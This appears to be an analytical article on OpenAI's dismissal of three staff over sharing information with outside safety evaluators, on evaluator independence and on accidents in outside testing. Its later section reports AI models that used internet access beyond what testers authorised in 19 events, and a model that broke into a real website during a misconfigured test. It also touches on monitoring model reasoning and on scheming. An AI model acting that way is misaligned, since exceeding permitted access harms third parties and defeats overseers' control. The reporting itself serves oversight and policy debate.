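A week later, Korbak and colleagues wrote to the SSC, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, they answer several accusations without saying which ones OpenAI gave as its formal reasons. They deny leaking information to a news site about a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own work. They also deny going beyond their jobs in contacts with outsiders. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message she reported it within minutes. They say nobody raised with them a further allegation, about sharing a memo to the board.

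Korbak and Balesni defend their sharing with evaluators by saying that the rules were still being written. Nobody had run an investigation like the one into Hugging Face before, and Korbak says he tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents, checked with his managers and coordinated with directors and senior executives. If that is right, dismissal looks very harsh. But both are defending themselves, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in stopping staff from deciding individually which secrets are safe to share. The directors who received the letter could settle much of this by reading the messages, the policies in force at the time and the managers' replies.

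Most cases of sharing are easy to classify. Korbak had to give METR internal information, because an investigator can't investigate with only public documents. Sending the same files to a journalist would be a leak. The hard cases resemble Balesni's work, where researchers at competing companies need to compare designs to agree not to build a dangerous one. The details they would have to exchange are both safety information and trade secrets.

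The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and worried that it might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. They also asked the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Six weeks later, METR was among the four organisations that OpenAI announced, so the company had not ended that work, but the worry about restricted access looks better founded.

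OpenAI's new protocols supply some of the clear rules they asked for. Employees on the approved list now know they may talk to Apollo, and everyone else knows to ask first. But employees will probably share less, especially after seeing three colleagues lose their jobs. A company could reduce this effect by writing down which kinds of information staff may share without asking, naming someone who can approve the rest within a day, and promising not to punish honest mistakes that employees report. The SSC has the authority to ask for such a policy, and would probably learn more from evaluators once it was in place.

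### Who checks the evaluators

METR now has the deepest access of any outside evaluator at a frontier company, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants.

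The point about authority is correct. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR's record since Gyges wrote is fairly reassuring about its independence. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, told readers how much the company had redacted, and criticised the monitoring. People with close ties to a company can still trust it too much when deciding what not to investigate, and a published report wouldn't reveal that.

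Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be experts in how tests can go wrong. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These safeguards help, but the field is small, and people move between its organizations. For example, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at AISI.

The White House accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design, and about narrow assessments that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Her first warning is relevant to Apollo, which has worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to reduce scheming and will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. That earlier work probably makes Apollo better at the job, but the SSC should know about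 it when reading the reports.

Evaluators can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had accidents with its models in July 2026. One, AISI, had deliberately given models internet access during a hacking exercise but hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. It found 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another company went beyond what it had authorised. AISI noticed after three days, stopped the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI six days after that. The other, a security testing company called Irregular, had meant to run its tests offline, but a setup mistake left them connected to the internet. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, which the model broke into. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed also happened in tests built by a single outside partner.

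A board that hires evaluators to reduce risk has to ask how they isolate dangerous tests, who can stop a test, and how soon they must report an accident. OpenAI said in August that it would review these points. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argued more broadly that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

Redaction makes it hard for other researchers to repeat a test, but a second evaluator with the same access could repeat it. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's training, so if one reports a problem that the other missed, the SSC should ask both why.
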